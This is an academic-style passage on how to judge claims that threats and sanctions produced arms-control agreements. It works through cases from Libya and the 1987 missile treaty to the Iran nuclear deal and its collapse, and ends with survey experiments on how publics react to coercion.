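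The timing of the final round supports the war as the explanation. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Qaddafi about weapons in October 2002. The reply came through Qaddafi's son Seif, who approached British intelligence early in 2003, as American forces gathered around Iraq. Qaddafi was certainly following events, and told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that March that nobody could say whether he would be a target. The nearest thing to a smoking gun is a remark that a spokesman for Silvio Berlusconi, then Italy's prime minister, gave the press later that year. Qaddafi had supposedly told Berlusconi that he would do what the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. The remark is second-hand, and it came from a government that had backed the war.

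However, Libya kept denying that it had a nuclear weapons programme for months after Baghdad fell. It stopped only when its negotiators learned what the Americans and British knew. In October 2003, American and British agents removed five containers of centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya. They kept the seizure secret and showed their evidence to Libya's intelligence chief. Less than two weeks later, the first team of experts was in Libya.

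The table gives each item an illustrative ratio. Other readers will want to change them.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, war needed to war not needed |
|---|---|
| Libya sought or held talks in 1992 and 1999 | 1 to 2 |
| It bought an enrichment plant while talks continued | 2 to 1 |
| It approached British intelligence as the invasion neared | 2 to 1 |
| Berlusconi's spokesman reported Qaddafi's fear | 2 to 1 |
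| It denied the programme for months after the invasion | 1 to 2 |

Multiplying even odds by these figures gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance, that the war was needed. A reader who ignores Berlusconi's spokesman, and thinks the first and last items count three to one against the war being needed, gets 31 per cent. Both sets of numbers are defensible, so the published evidence does not settle whether Libya would have disarmed in 2003 without the invasion.

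The evidence that the invasion was not enough is much stronger. Qaddafi suspected that the talks were a trap to disarm him before an attack. Pauly describes how the two governments tried to change his mind. They kept American officials who opposed a deal out of the talks and told Israel nothing, and Bush wrote Qaddafi a letter. According to Seif, the discreet handling of the *BBC China* persuaded his father that the two governments were acting in good faith and not building a case for war.

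Pauly concludes that sharing the intelligence worked as an assurance, because Libya could now confess without telling its opponents anything new. Another, simpler explanation is that denial had become pointless. An American negotiator reportedly told Libya's intelligence chief that he was a drowning man and the American was the lifeguard, which sounds more like pressure than reassurance. If the shipment had been exposed publicly, Libya would have faced the pressure without the reassurance, and its response would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

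Nearly all the witnesses had something to gain. Bush and Cheney were defending an unpopular war, the negotiators were describing their own success, and Seif wanted good relations with the West. The fate of Libya's official archives since the 2011 civil war is unknown, so the document that could settle the argument may no longer exist. The United States and Britain helped overthrow Qaddafi in that war, eight years after assuring him that they wanted to change Libya's policy, not its regime.

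### South Korea, Taiwan and Osirak

In the early 1970s South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that this would endanger the alliance and American help with nuclear power, and South Korea dropped the purchase in early 1976. Miller counts the case as a success for American pressure in the 1970s, but Pauly lists South Korea's concession as dating from 1981. A concession in 1976 closely follows a threat, whereas by 1981 President Park Chung-hee was dead and Chun Doo-hwan, who had become president in 1980, needed Washington's recognition, so an inducement becomes a serious rival explanation.

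Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop its work on extracting plutonium, again under American pressure. Pauly records two Taiwanese concessions, one lasting from 1976 to 1981 and another that began in 1988. The second followed the defection to the United States of Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who brought evidence that the work had resumed. A researcher who ended the study in 1977 would have recorded a complete success. American pressure got a promise quickly, but the limits held only after an insider exposed the cheating. Both countries were also clients of the United States, not rivals.

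In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak* found that the raid prompted Saddam to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, although many people had for years cited it as proof that bombing can stop one. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a committed weapons programme. The raid also closed off the plutonium route and pushed Iraqi scientists towards enriching uranium, which was slower and harder, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

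The sequence is consistent with the attack having caused the secret programme, although Iraq was also at war with Iran and might have sought a bomb anyway. For arms control, the most important effect was on inspections. The Osirak reactor had been under international safeguards, but the programme that replaced it was hidden from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. Pauly reports that Libya took note of the raid and tried to keep its own enrichment sites secret and mobile. An attack on one country can therefore affect inspections in another, so researchers cannot treat the two as independent cases.

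### Pauly's four cases

*The Art of Coercion* contains the most thorough set of case studies on assurance. Pauly starts from 34 states that pursued nuclear weapons and finds 21 attempts to stop 14 of them by threatening sanctions or force. Fifteen of the attempts, or 71 per cent, won some concession.

Pauly's 71 per cent success rate is far higher than the rate in Miller's study, which found that sanctions stopped only three of 22 active programmes, mainly because the two define success differently. Pauly counts any concession, including a cancelled purchase or a visit by inspectors, even if it proved temporary. His list gives end dates for four of the 15 concessions, and South Africa built a nuclear arsenal after making a fifth in 1977. He also treats a renewed attempt as a new case, so Taiwan's broken promise and its later surrender count as two successes. The 71 per cent is therefore a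 fair estimate of how often threats win some concession, but a poor guide to how long the resulting limits last.

Pauly chose four countries from the 21 attempts to study closely: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He wanted states that had run a serious programme, come under pressure and later complied, and whose leaders had left evidence of their thinking. The sources include South African government papers, recordings of Saddam's meetings, the archives of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and interviews. For each point where leaders reconsidered their policy, he rated how believable they found the threat and the assurance (low, medium or high). He then compared each government with itself at an earlier date, which holds constant much of what differs between countries.

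Choosing countries that eventually complied leaves out those that never did, such as Pakistan. The comparison over time partly makes up for this, because every case includes years of defiance. But it cannot show whether assurances would have persuaded a government determined to have the bomb.

Pauly concludes that targets gave way when assurances became more believable, and that a more believable threat was not enough. South African leaders saw no point in conceding on nuclear weapons while the same sanctions also punished apartheid. By Pauly's account, they later dismantled their arsenal because they did not want a Black-majority government to inherit it, so it is odd that his list includes a South African concession to American pressure from 1989. Iran negotiated seriously over the 2015 nuclear deal only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, the opposite of what one would expect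 if fear alone made states negotiate.

The Iraqi recordings are the best evidence in the book because Saddam was speaking in private. He told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Shortly before he ended cooperation in August 1998, he complained that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands and might spend ten more years on the rest for nothing. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said of the banned weapons. A postwar report by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also listed, among Iraq's reasons for ending cooperation, the belief that it would never be declared in compliance.

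Two episodes count against the claim that a target never concedes without an assurance. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely whatever it did, and Pauly says his theory fails this test. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on a weapon when American troops were in neighboring Iraq and nobody had tried to reassure it. He responds that Iran's concession was partial, and that a target will accept a weaker assurance when the threatened punishment is severe.

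That answer fits the bargaining logic described earlier, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a state concedes after receiving assurances, the theory is confirmed, and if it concedes without them, the concession can be explained by saying the threat was so severe that even a faint assurance was enough. To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to specify in advance how much assurance a threat of a given severity requires, and rate the leaders' beliefs without knowing what they later did. Recordings like Saddam's make that possible for Iraq, but most of the testimony on Libya comes from people who already knew the outcome.

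## Counterfactual claims that coercion produced an agreement

When Dick Cheney said that the Iraq war had made Libya disarm, he implied that Libya would have kept its weapons programmes without the war. Every claim that a threat produced an agreement depends on a similar counterfactual, though people often leave it unstated.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run an experiment have only two ways to support a causal claim. They can compare the case with real cases without the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it and argue about what would have followed. Statistical studies also depend on counterfactuals. A regression shows the effect of threats only if the unmeasured causes of agreement would have stayed the same, on average, had governments made threats where they made none. Researchers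 can calculate a margin of error for a regression, but not for an imagined case, which they support with general principles and known facts.

### Four different claims

People who say that a threat worked may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it implies | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat was necessary | Without it, there would have been no agreement | The target was already offering similar terms |
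| The threat was sufficient | With it, an agreement would have followed whatever else happened | The same threat stood for years and no agreement came |
| The threat brought the agreement sooner | Without it, the same agreement would have come later | The threat interrupted talks that were making progress |
| The threat changed the terms | Without it, the two sides would have agreed on different limits | Drafts from before the threat match the final text |

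Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that even if a threat was sufficient to produce an agreement, we can't infer what would have happened without it, because something else might also have been enough. Calling the threat necessary means that there would have been no agreement without it. A historian can therefore refute a claim of sufficiency by finding a period in which the threat was in place and the target refused, but to refute a claim of necessity has to argue that the agreement would have happened without the threat.

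Being necessary for an outcome is also a weak reason to call something a cause. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles would not have existed in its actual form if Mikhail Gorbachev's parents had never met, but nobody thinks their meeting explains it. Fearon discusses an older version of this puzzle, whether the length of Cleopatra's nose caused the First World War. One of his answers is that a cause must also have made the outcome noticeably more likely than the alternatives.

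A threat can raise the chance of agreement a good deal and still have been unnecessary in many of the cases where agreement followed. Let P₁ be the chance of agreement with a threat and P₀ the chance without one. If threats never wreck a deal that would otherwise have happened, the share of agreements that needed the threat is

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

Suppose that 60 of 100 threatened governments sign an agreement, and that 30 of the 100 would have signed without a threat. The threats doubled the number of agreements. If all 30 of those governments still signed when threatened, half of the 60 agreements needed a threat. If the threats drove away ten of the 30, then 40 of the 60 agreements needed one, or 67 per cent. Even a researcher who knew the signing rates with and without threats exactly could not tell from them whether a particular agreement needed a threat.

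### Criteria for judging an imagined history

In their 1996 edited volume *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for counterfactual arguments. The first is that the researcher should state clearly what is being changed, called the *antecedent*, and what is supposed to follow. "Without sanctions on Iran" could mean no sanctions since 1979 or just none of those added after 2010, which imply very different histories.

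The antecedent must also be consistent with the other facts that the argument relies on, a requirement philosophers call *cotenability*. Fearon's example is the claim that war would have been much less likely in 1914 if European leaders had not believed so strongly in attacking first. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, objected that even if leaders could have believed otherwise, purely defensive armies would have left the great powers unable to protect their allies, which might have led to other wars.

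Researchers should also change as little history as possible. Close elections, sudden deaths and decisions that nearly went the other way make good antecedents. A democratic Soviet Union is a poor one, because whatever made it democratic would have changed much else. Levy thinks an option that leaders rejected as too expensive or politically ruinous is also a poor choice, since only a different sort of government would have taken it.

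The remaining criteria are that the predicted result should fit established theory, fit the statistical evidence on similar cases, and have further implications that are testable in the real world. Levy treats the last two as part of what makes a theory established. He also accepts other kinds of evidence, because international relations has few reliable statistical laws.

Levy adds three refinements. Predictions should be short-range, because errors accumulate. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 33 per cent chance. Researchers should also ask whether a later development would have returned events to their original course, which Levy calls a *redirecting counterfactual*. The United States escalated the war in Vietnam after a Vietcong attack on its base at Pleiku in 1965, but McGeorge Bundy, the national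 security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Finally, researchers should test an imagined history against the best rival version. For example, Frank Harvey examined the views of Al Gore and his likely advisers, along with the intelligence they would have received, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded Iraq, contrary to what many people assume.

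Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, finds many of the criteria social scientists have proposed for counterfactuals unrealistic and too restrictive. This criticism is reasonable, since hardly any claim about a treaty would meet all of them. The criteria are more useful for judging which of two counterfactuals is better supported than as a minimum standard that each must meet.

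### The 1987 missile treaty

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there from 1983, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. The decision was a compellent threat with an assurance, because NATO would scale back its plans if the talks succeeded. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles. Moscow refused to scrap its existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of a deployment that had not yet begun.

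The first American missiles arrived in November 1983 and the Soviet delegation walked out. In January 1985 the two governments agreed to resume talks, two months before Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He and Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987. According to *Milestones*, the US State Department's diplomatic history, it was the first arms treaty to require the destruction of existing weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

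George Bush made the popular case for coercion in 1992, when he said that "peace through strength" had worked. A better case rests on the Pershing II, one of the two American missile types at issue, which Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) describe in *The INF Treaty of 1987* as a threat against which the Soviet Union had no defence. Soviet officials put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". Removing the missile did benefit the Soviet Union, though Gorbachev had reason to exaggerate, since he was defending a treaty under which his country gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

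A suitable test of this claim supposes that West Germany refused the missiles in November 1983. The opposition Social Democrats voted against them, so the party would have had to stay in power after 1982, which is a moderately small change to history. With no American missiles in West Germany, Soviet leaders would have got much of what they wanted without making concessions, and the United States would have had far less to trade for the SS-20s.

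The missiles' arrival stopped the talks for more than a year, which counts against the claim that coercion produced the treaty. The treaty came only after a new Soviet leader took power, and he conceded more than the missiles can easily explain. The Soviet side had insisted on settling medium-range missiles together with long-range missiles and American missile defences. History News Network, drawing on declassified documents, reports that the Soviet side dropped that condition in 1987 and also gave up the SS-23, a newer missile of shorter range. National Security Archive (2019) adds that proposals for even more intrusive inspections came mostly from the Soviet side. Fear of the Pershing II might explain why a government would trade away its SS-20s, but it does not easily explain why it would volunteer extra inspections.

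Gorbachev also faced other pressures. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that changes in world production strained the Soviet economy and influenced its foreign policy more than scholars had thought. Gorbachev, quoted in another article on History News Network, said that he had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations into his thinking. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied being overawed by American military power. This is compatible with the remark about the pistol, because a leader can be unimpressed by a rival's general military build-up and still want one particular missile removed.

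Published Soviet records do not settle whether the Pershing deployment produced the agreement. In the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, a record of a February 1987 Politburo meeting, Gorbachev says the Geneva talks are coming to a dead end and complains of American "insolence". Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggests separating the SS-20s from the other issues, although he calls this a step backwards. Both men were trying to rescue a stalled negotiation, which they might have done even without Pershings in West Germany.

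Fearon's rule for weighing two causes is to remove each in turn and compare the results. The 16 months before Gorbachev took office partly match the case with the missiles but without him. In that time his predecessors walked out of talks and then agreed to new ones, but signed nothing. The missiles were therefore enough to bring Moscow back to negotiations, perhaps with some help from Soviet worry about American missile defences. They had not yet produced a treaty, but 16 months under two dying leaders is a short test.

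We cannot observe what Gorbachev would have done without the missiles. He froze SS-20 deployments in Europe in April 1985 and announced large unilateral troop cuts in 1988, so he might well have reduced the SS-20 force anyway. It is harder to imagine him destroying every SS-20, in Asia as well as Europe, for nothing in return. A West German refusal of the missiles in 1983 would also have changed Soviet plans, because Soviet and NATO planning influenced each other, as Savranskaya and Blanton (2021) stress in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. The United States began putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines in 1984, and it might have sent more of them to European waters if West Germany had refused. Moscow would then have faced a similar threat from the sea.

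The missiles were probably necessary for the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed, because it traded one side's missiles for the other's, but they were not sufficient. The claim that they changed the terms is the best supported of the four. In 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, with no Pershing IIs, but both governments rejected it. The threat of deployment had produced a draft with weaker limits than the treaty signed after deployment. That treaty came five years after the draft, so it is doubtful that deployment brought an agreement sooner.

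The Pershings also differed from most punishments in that NATO could remove them, so the harm continued until the Soviet Union agreed and stopped once it did. A state that bombs an enrichment plant can't offer to reverse the damage in exchange for an agreement.

### The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran

Between 2010 and 2012 the United Nations, the United States and the European Union greatly tightened sanctions on Iran, and in July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. That same month American officials met Iranians secretly in Oman. At a second meeting, in March 2013, they indicated that the United States might accept limited uranium enrichment in Iran, which it had opposed for a decade. Hassan Rouhani won the Iranian presidency in June 2013 after promising to get sanctions eased. The two sides reached an interim agreement that November and a full one in July 2015. Iran, which had installed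 about 19,000 centrifuges, agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060, keep only a small stockpile of enriched uranium and allow extensive inspections.

Supporters of sanctions can answer the objection that Rouhani's election produced the deal. Talks began before the election, when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, allowed the Oman meetings while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president. The election also depended partly on the sanctions. Rouhani campaigned on the damage they were doing, so his victory may have been one of the ways they worked. A historian who argues that Rouhani would have won without sanctions has to explain what he would have campaigned on instead.

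The negotiations are easier to imagine without the American concession. Suppose President Barack Obama had kept the sanctions but continued to demand that Iran stop enriching altogether. This changes one recent decision by one government, and the alternative is the policy that government already had. Iran had resisted a permanent halt under both light and heavy sanctions, so it would very probably have refused again. Sanctions were therefore not sufficient to produce the agreement, and the concession was almost certainly necessary.

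Whether the sanctions were also necessary depends on how one interprets an offer Iran made in March 2005. It proposed to Britain, France and Germany that it start with 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The Europeans, like the Americans, wanted Iran to have none and did not take up the offer. The first UN sanctions on the programme came 21 months later. Critics of sanctions can argue that a limited deal was available before most of the pressure began, and that ten years of pressure ended with an agreement allowing more centrifuges. But the 3,000 were only a first phase, and Iran intended to build many more. Iran also already faced threats in 2005, since American troops were in Iraq and Washington wanted the Security Council to take up Iran's case.

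Miller's and Pauly's success rates cannot show which of these accounts is correct. No American president offered to accept limited enrichment without the sanctions, so the case needed for comparison is missing. The best-supported claim is that sanctions and the concession on enrichment together produced the 2015 deal. It is much less certain that a deal would have been impossible without sanctions, and the 2005 offer is evidence against the claim that sanctions brought one sooner.

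### From withdrawal to war

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, hoping for stricter terms. Inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

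The withdrawal has an unusually good counterfactual. Hillary Clinton, who supported the agreement, lost the 2016 American election by fewer than 80,000 votes in three states. If she had won, the United States would very probably have stayed in the agreement, and Iran would probably have kept within the limits through 2019. The claim that there would have been no war in 2026 is much weaker. A later president might have withdrawn in 2021. Even without a withdrawal, the cap on centrifuges was due to expire in January 2026, which could have caused a crisis, although the limits on enrichment level and the stockpile were to last until 2031.

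The United States and Iran opened new talks in April 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round, and American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei. Reports conflict on whether the nuclear sites were hit again, but La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that all three were. If so, a researcher cannot attribute the present state of the sites, or Iran's refusal to open them, to the 2025 strikes alone.

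In June 2026 the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum meant to end the war and allow 60 days of talks. They disagreed almost at once about what it required. In Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said inspections would take place. The same day, Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said Iran had no plans to admit inspectors to the bombed sites before a final agreement and practical steps to lift sanctions. Two days later, in The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026), Grossi insisted that complying with the memorandum meant giving the IAEA access. A dataset that recorded only whether a document existed would count the memorandum as terms signed, although the governments disagreed about whether those terms included inspections.

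Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said in Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* that fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement. By late November the talks had stalled. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Araghchi refused to send the uranium abroad and asked what an agreement was worth if war might resume two months later. His question raises the problem of assurance that Pauly describes, but a negotiator holding out for better terms would also ask it.

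Iran had by then kept inspectors out of the main sites for more than 16 months. On 15 November Gharibabadi said that they would stay out until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He also suggested that the IAEA's request was probably an attempt to learn how well American weapons had worked. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this fear of revealing military information through inspections, which is consistent with inspectors being allowed to visit the power station at Bushehr but not the bombed sites. However, the bombed sites are also where the agency last located Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, so Iran may also be hiding it.

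### How the date and the baseline change the verdict

An analyst could have declared pressure on Iran a success or a failure several times since 2010.

| Date | What an observer would have seen | Likely verdict on pressure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Severe sanctions, more centrifuges, no agreement | Failure |
| July 2015 | Terms signed | Success |
| Early 2018 | Inspectors at work and limits kept | Success at all four stages |
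| End of 2021 | Restored sanctions, enrichment to 60 per cent | Failure |
| Late June 2026 | A memorandum signed after two wars | Partial success |
| November 2026 | No final agreement and no access to the main sites | Failure |

These verdicts do not all concern the same pressure. The 2010–12 sanctions on Iran preceded an agreement that worked until the United States left it in 2018, and it would be unfair to blame them for what Iran did after that. But the collapse still matters to a government considering a similar policy, because the legislative and executive powers that let Washington impose the sanctions also let it restore them.

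Even with the date fixed at November 2026, the answer depends on the baseline. The result is plainly worse than the situation in early 2018, when inspectors could check a small stockpile of low-enriched uranium. The comparison with early June 2025 is mixed. Bombing damaged the enrichment plants, and Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild them. But the agency no longer knows what has happened to the uranium, and the talks of 2025 have not led to an agreement. The result could be better or worse than if Iran had faced no pressure since 2010, because Iran might then have built a bomb or settled for something like its 2005 offer.

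The most useful baseline is the best option the government had when it decided to act. In May 2018 that was staying in the agreement, and the withdrawal did badly by comparison. In June 2025 it was holding the sixth round of talks, whose result nobody knows. Judging each decision this way also keeps supporters of pressure from crediting it with the 2015 agreement while blaming others for everything since, as they commonly do. Their opponents sometimes do the reverse. A final agreement in 2027 would change the comparison again, and supporters would then need to show that its limits were better than those the United States gave up in 2018, or at least worth the two wars.

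### A checklist for claims of successful coercion

1. Does the claim say whether the threat was necessary, was sufficient, brought the agreement sooner or changed its terms?
2. Which decision would have been different, on what date, and what would the government have done instead?
3. Did leaders seriously consider that alternative, or did the actual choice turn on something close to chance, such as a narrow election?
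4. Could the other facts in the argument have stayed the same? Rouhani's victory might not have survived the removal of sanctions.
5. What evidence from other cases supports the predicted result?
6. What should appear in the records if the claim is true? If the Pershings drove Soviet concessions, for example, Politburo members should have discussed them when they decided to concede.
7. Would another threat, leader or crisis have led to the same result anyway?
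8. What did the target receive in return, and would it have signed under the same threat without that?
9. Did the researcher choose the stage of agreement and the date of measurement before looking at the outcome, and does the verdict hold a few years later?
10. How does the claim compare with the most plausible history in which the two sides reached an agreement without the threat?

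## Survey experiments on public reactions to threats and sanctions

In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to read different accounts of a dispute. The accounts differ in one respect, such as whether a foreign government makes a threat. In a large sample the groups will be similar in age, politics and everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the difference between the accounts. The method is a limited substitute for rerunning history, for example to see how Iranians would have felt about a nuclear deal in the years before 2015 without sanctions.

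Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to read about a dispute, half with a threat and half without. If 42 per cent of those who read about the threat support a deal, compared with 50 per cent of the others, the threat lowered support by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Because the threat is assigned at random, a weapons programme's progress cannot confound this comparison as it does comparisons in the historical record. However, the experiment measures only opinions, which are one influence among several on whether a government signs.

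### Rally effects and reactance

A *rally effect* is a rise in support for one's own government under outside pressure. Approval of President George W. Bush rose 39 points, to 90 per cent, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the University of Maryland's *War with No Rally* (2026). No such rise followed the start of the 2026 war with Iran, in which the United States was the attacker.

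*Reactance* is resisting a demand because someone is trying to force it on you. It does not require loyalty to the government. An Iranian who wants the Islamic Republic gone may still resent Washington for dictating what Iranian scientists can do.

A survey has to ask about the government and the demanded policy separately to distinguish respondents' views of each. Even then, a loyal citizen may oppose a deal only because the government does. Researchers can separate these views better by also varying what respondents read about their own government or the foreign one.

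| What the researcher compares | If threats cause a rally | If threats cause reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Own government favours the deal, or opposes it | The threat raises support for a deal that the government favours | The threat lowers support for the deal in both cases |
| Foreign harm with a demand attached, or without one | Support for the government rises in both cases | Resistance appears only when there is a demand |
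| Supporters and critics of the government | Mostly supporters react | Critics react too |

The first row matters most for arms control because a government that wants a deal could use a rally to win public support for it, while reactance would make that support harder to win.

The political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* that reactance is one reason targets stand firm against threats. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have often tested it on health advice. Because earlier findings on how forceful language affects persuasion were inconsistent, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 10,658 people. A demand to close an enrichment plant also differs greatly from advice to stop smoking, so the psychology alone cannot establish how a threatened public will react.

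### Reactions in countries under pressure

The United States and the European Union sanctioned Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, tested whether the sanctions rallied Russians behind their leaders. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Do Economic Sanctions Cause Rally Around Flag* describes his first survey, of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Russians in November 2016. Frye randomly varied the wording of the questions to remind some respondents of the sanctions before they gave their views. The reminder had little effect on support for the Russian leadership.

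Mentioning the sanctions lowered approval of the United States and the EU, but only among supporters of President Vladimir Putin, as Frye explains in The Moscow Times' *Crimea Economic Sanctions and Rally Around the Flag in Russia* (2024). Reminding respondents how badly the economy had done since 2014 sharply reduced support for the government among both Putin's supporters and sceptics. The sanctions had probably contributed to the weak economy, so they may have reduced support for the government by lowering living standards, even though mentioning them did not.

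In a second survey, in January 2017, Frye reminded some respondents of both the sanctions and the annexation, and others of only the sanctions. Average support for the government was 3.71 in the first group and 3.59 in the second, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02) according to his paper for the Center on Global Energy Policy. Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019) concludes that Russians react more strongly to the reason for the sanctions than to the sanctions themselves. Someone who looked only at Putin's rising ratings in 2014 could have attributed to the sanctions an increase that the annexation caused.

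Studies in other countries have found more of a backlash. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, Grossman, Manekin and Margalit studied Israel after the EU decided in 2015 to label goods from settlements in the West Bank. The decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. The researchers then ran an experiment that varied the type of sanction and who imposed it. Israelis became more willing to make concessions only when the sanction was a comprehensive boycott by a country they saw as a key ally, which was the least likely scenario.

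Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, examined Chinese reactions to American pressure over the value of China's currency and concluded that economic coercion can reduce public support for the change it is meant to bring about. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, used three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021 to study reactions to the trade barriers the United States had imposed since 2018. They argue that such barriers turn the public against free trade in general, including trade with countries that did not impose them. If opinion about arms control worked the same way, an American threat could make Chinese citizens warier of an agreement with any country.

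*The effect of sanction threats on public opinion* (Cilizoglu, Tokdemir and Zarpli, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, conducted in April 2021 with 2,522 people in Türkiye. The researchers presented participants with a threat of sanctions, varying how likely the sanctions were, how much they would cost the economy and what Türkiye would gain by complying. Neither the prospect of hardship nor the promise of a reward significantly increased support for concessions, though the compliance inequality suggests that both should.

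How the sender explains its sanctions may also affect public reactions. Mikkel Sejersen's *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (2020) used a survey experiment in Venezuela to test whether a sanctioning government can prevent a rally around the flag by changing how it frames its sanctions. This comparison is useful for policy because a government that has already decided on sanctions can still choose what to say about them.

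The results from Russia, Israel, China and Türkiye conflict less than they seem to. Frye measured support for the government, while the others measured support for a policy, and a threat can harden opinion on a policy without raising support for the government. Russians had also lived under sanctions for more than two years by the time Frye interviewed them. Reminding people of something they already know is a weak treatment, so the first announcement in 2014 could have had an effect that his survey could not detect. The demands also differed. Many people have no settled view on a technical matter like a currency's exchange rate, and an American demand may be the first thing they learn about it, whereas Israelis had argued about the settlements for decades. None of these studies varied all of these factors at once, so we can only guess which matters most.

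### Provocation and assurances

Reactance is not the only reason a threat might stiffen resistance. A threat can reveal that the other side is more hostile than people thought, or persuade them that giving in once will invite more demands. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tried to separate these explanations. In February 2016 they asked 1,761 Americans, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to read about a dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. Chance assigned each person one of five endings:

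- no further information;
- China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies;
- a Chinese plane makes several dangerous passes and collides with an American one, killing the pilot;
- the Chinese plane makes the same passes and narrowly misses;
- an American pilot dies when his plane crashes in a storm.

The shooting raised the share willing to use force to assert the American claim from 40 to 64 per cent. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 to 58 per cent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27 to 38 per cent.

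The Chinese pilot behaves the same way in the collision and near-miss accounts, so readers learn the same things about China's intentions, and only luck decides whether the American dies. Readers of the collision account still preferred more escalation than readers of the near-miss account. A pilot's death in the storm had no such effect, so losing a pilot did not by itself make people want to escalate. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that honour, vengeance and reputation probably explain at least part of the reaction. Both the shooting and the collision made "punishing China" and honouring the dead pilot more important to respondents, although avoiding a deadly conflict remained their main concern.

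This is good evidence that harm can provoke a public. It is less informative about threats, because the strongest reaction followed an attack that China had already carried out. Another limitation is that the survey measured how far respondents thought the United States should go to assert its claim, but not their views on negotiations. Someone who wants the air force to keep flying may also want diplomats to agree on safer distances between planes.

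Several pilot surveys, including one in China, gave similar results. In later experiments in China by Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, 2022), leaders who publicly invoked a foreign provocation faced more disapproval if they then failed to act tough. This suggests that leaders have some control over the public reaction. A government that hopes to negotiate therefore has reason to keep quiet about a threat, which is easier if the threat was made privately.

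Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested what makes people willing to give in to threats. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine themselves advising the government in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses.

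The experiment randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a territorial bargain with Vietnam for five years or had pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents chose among four answers, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also estimated how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and if it complied.

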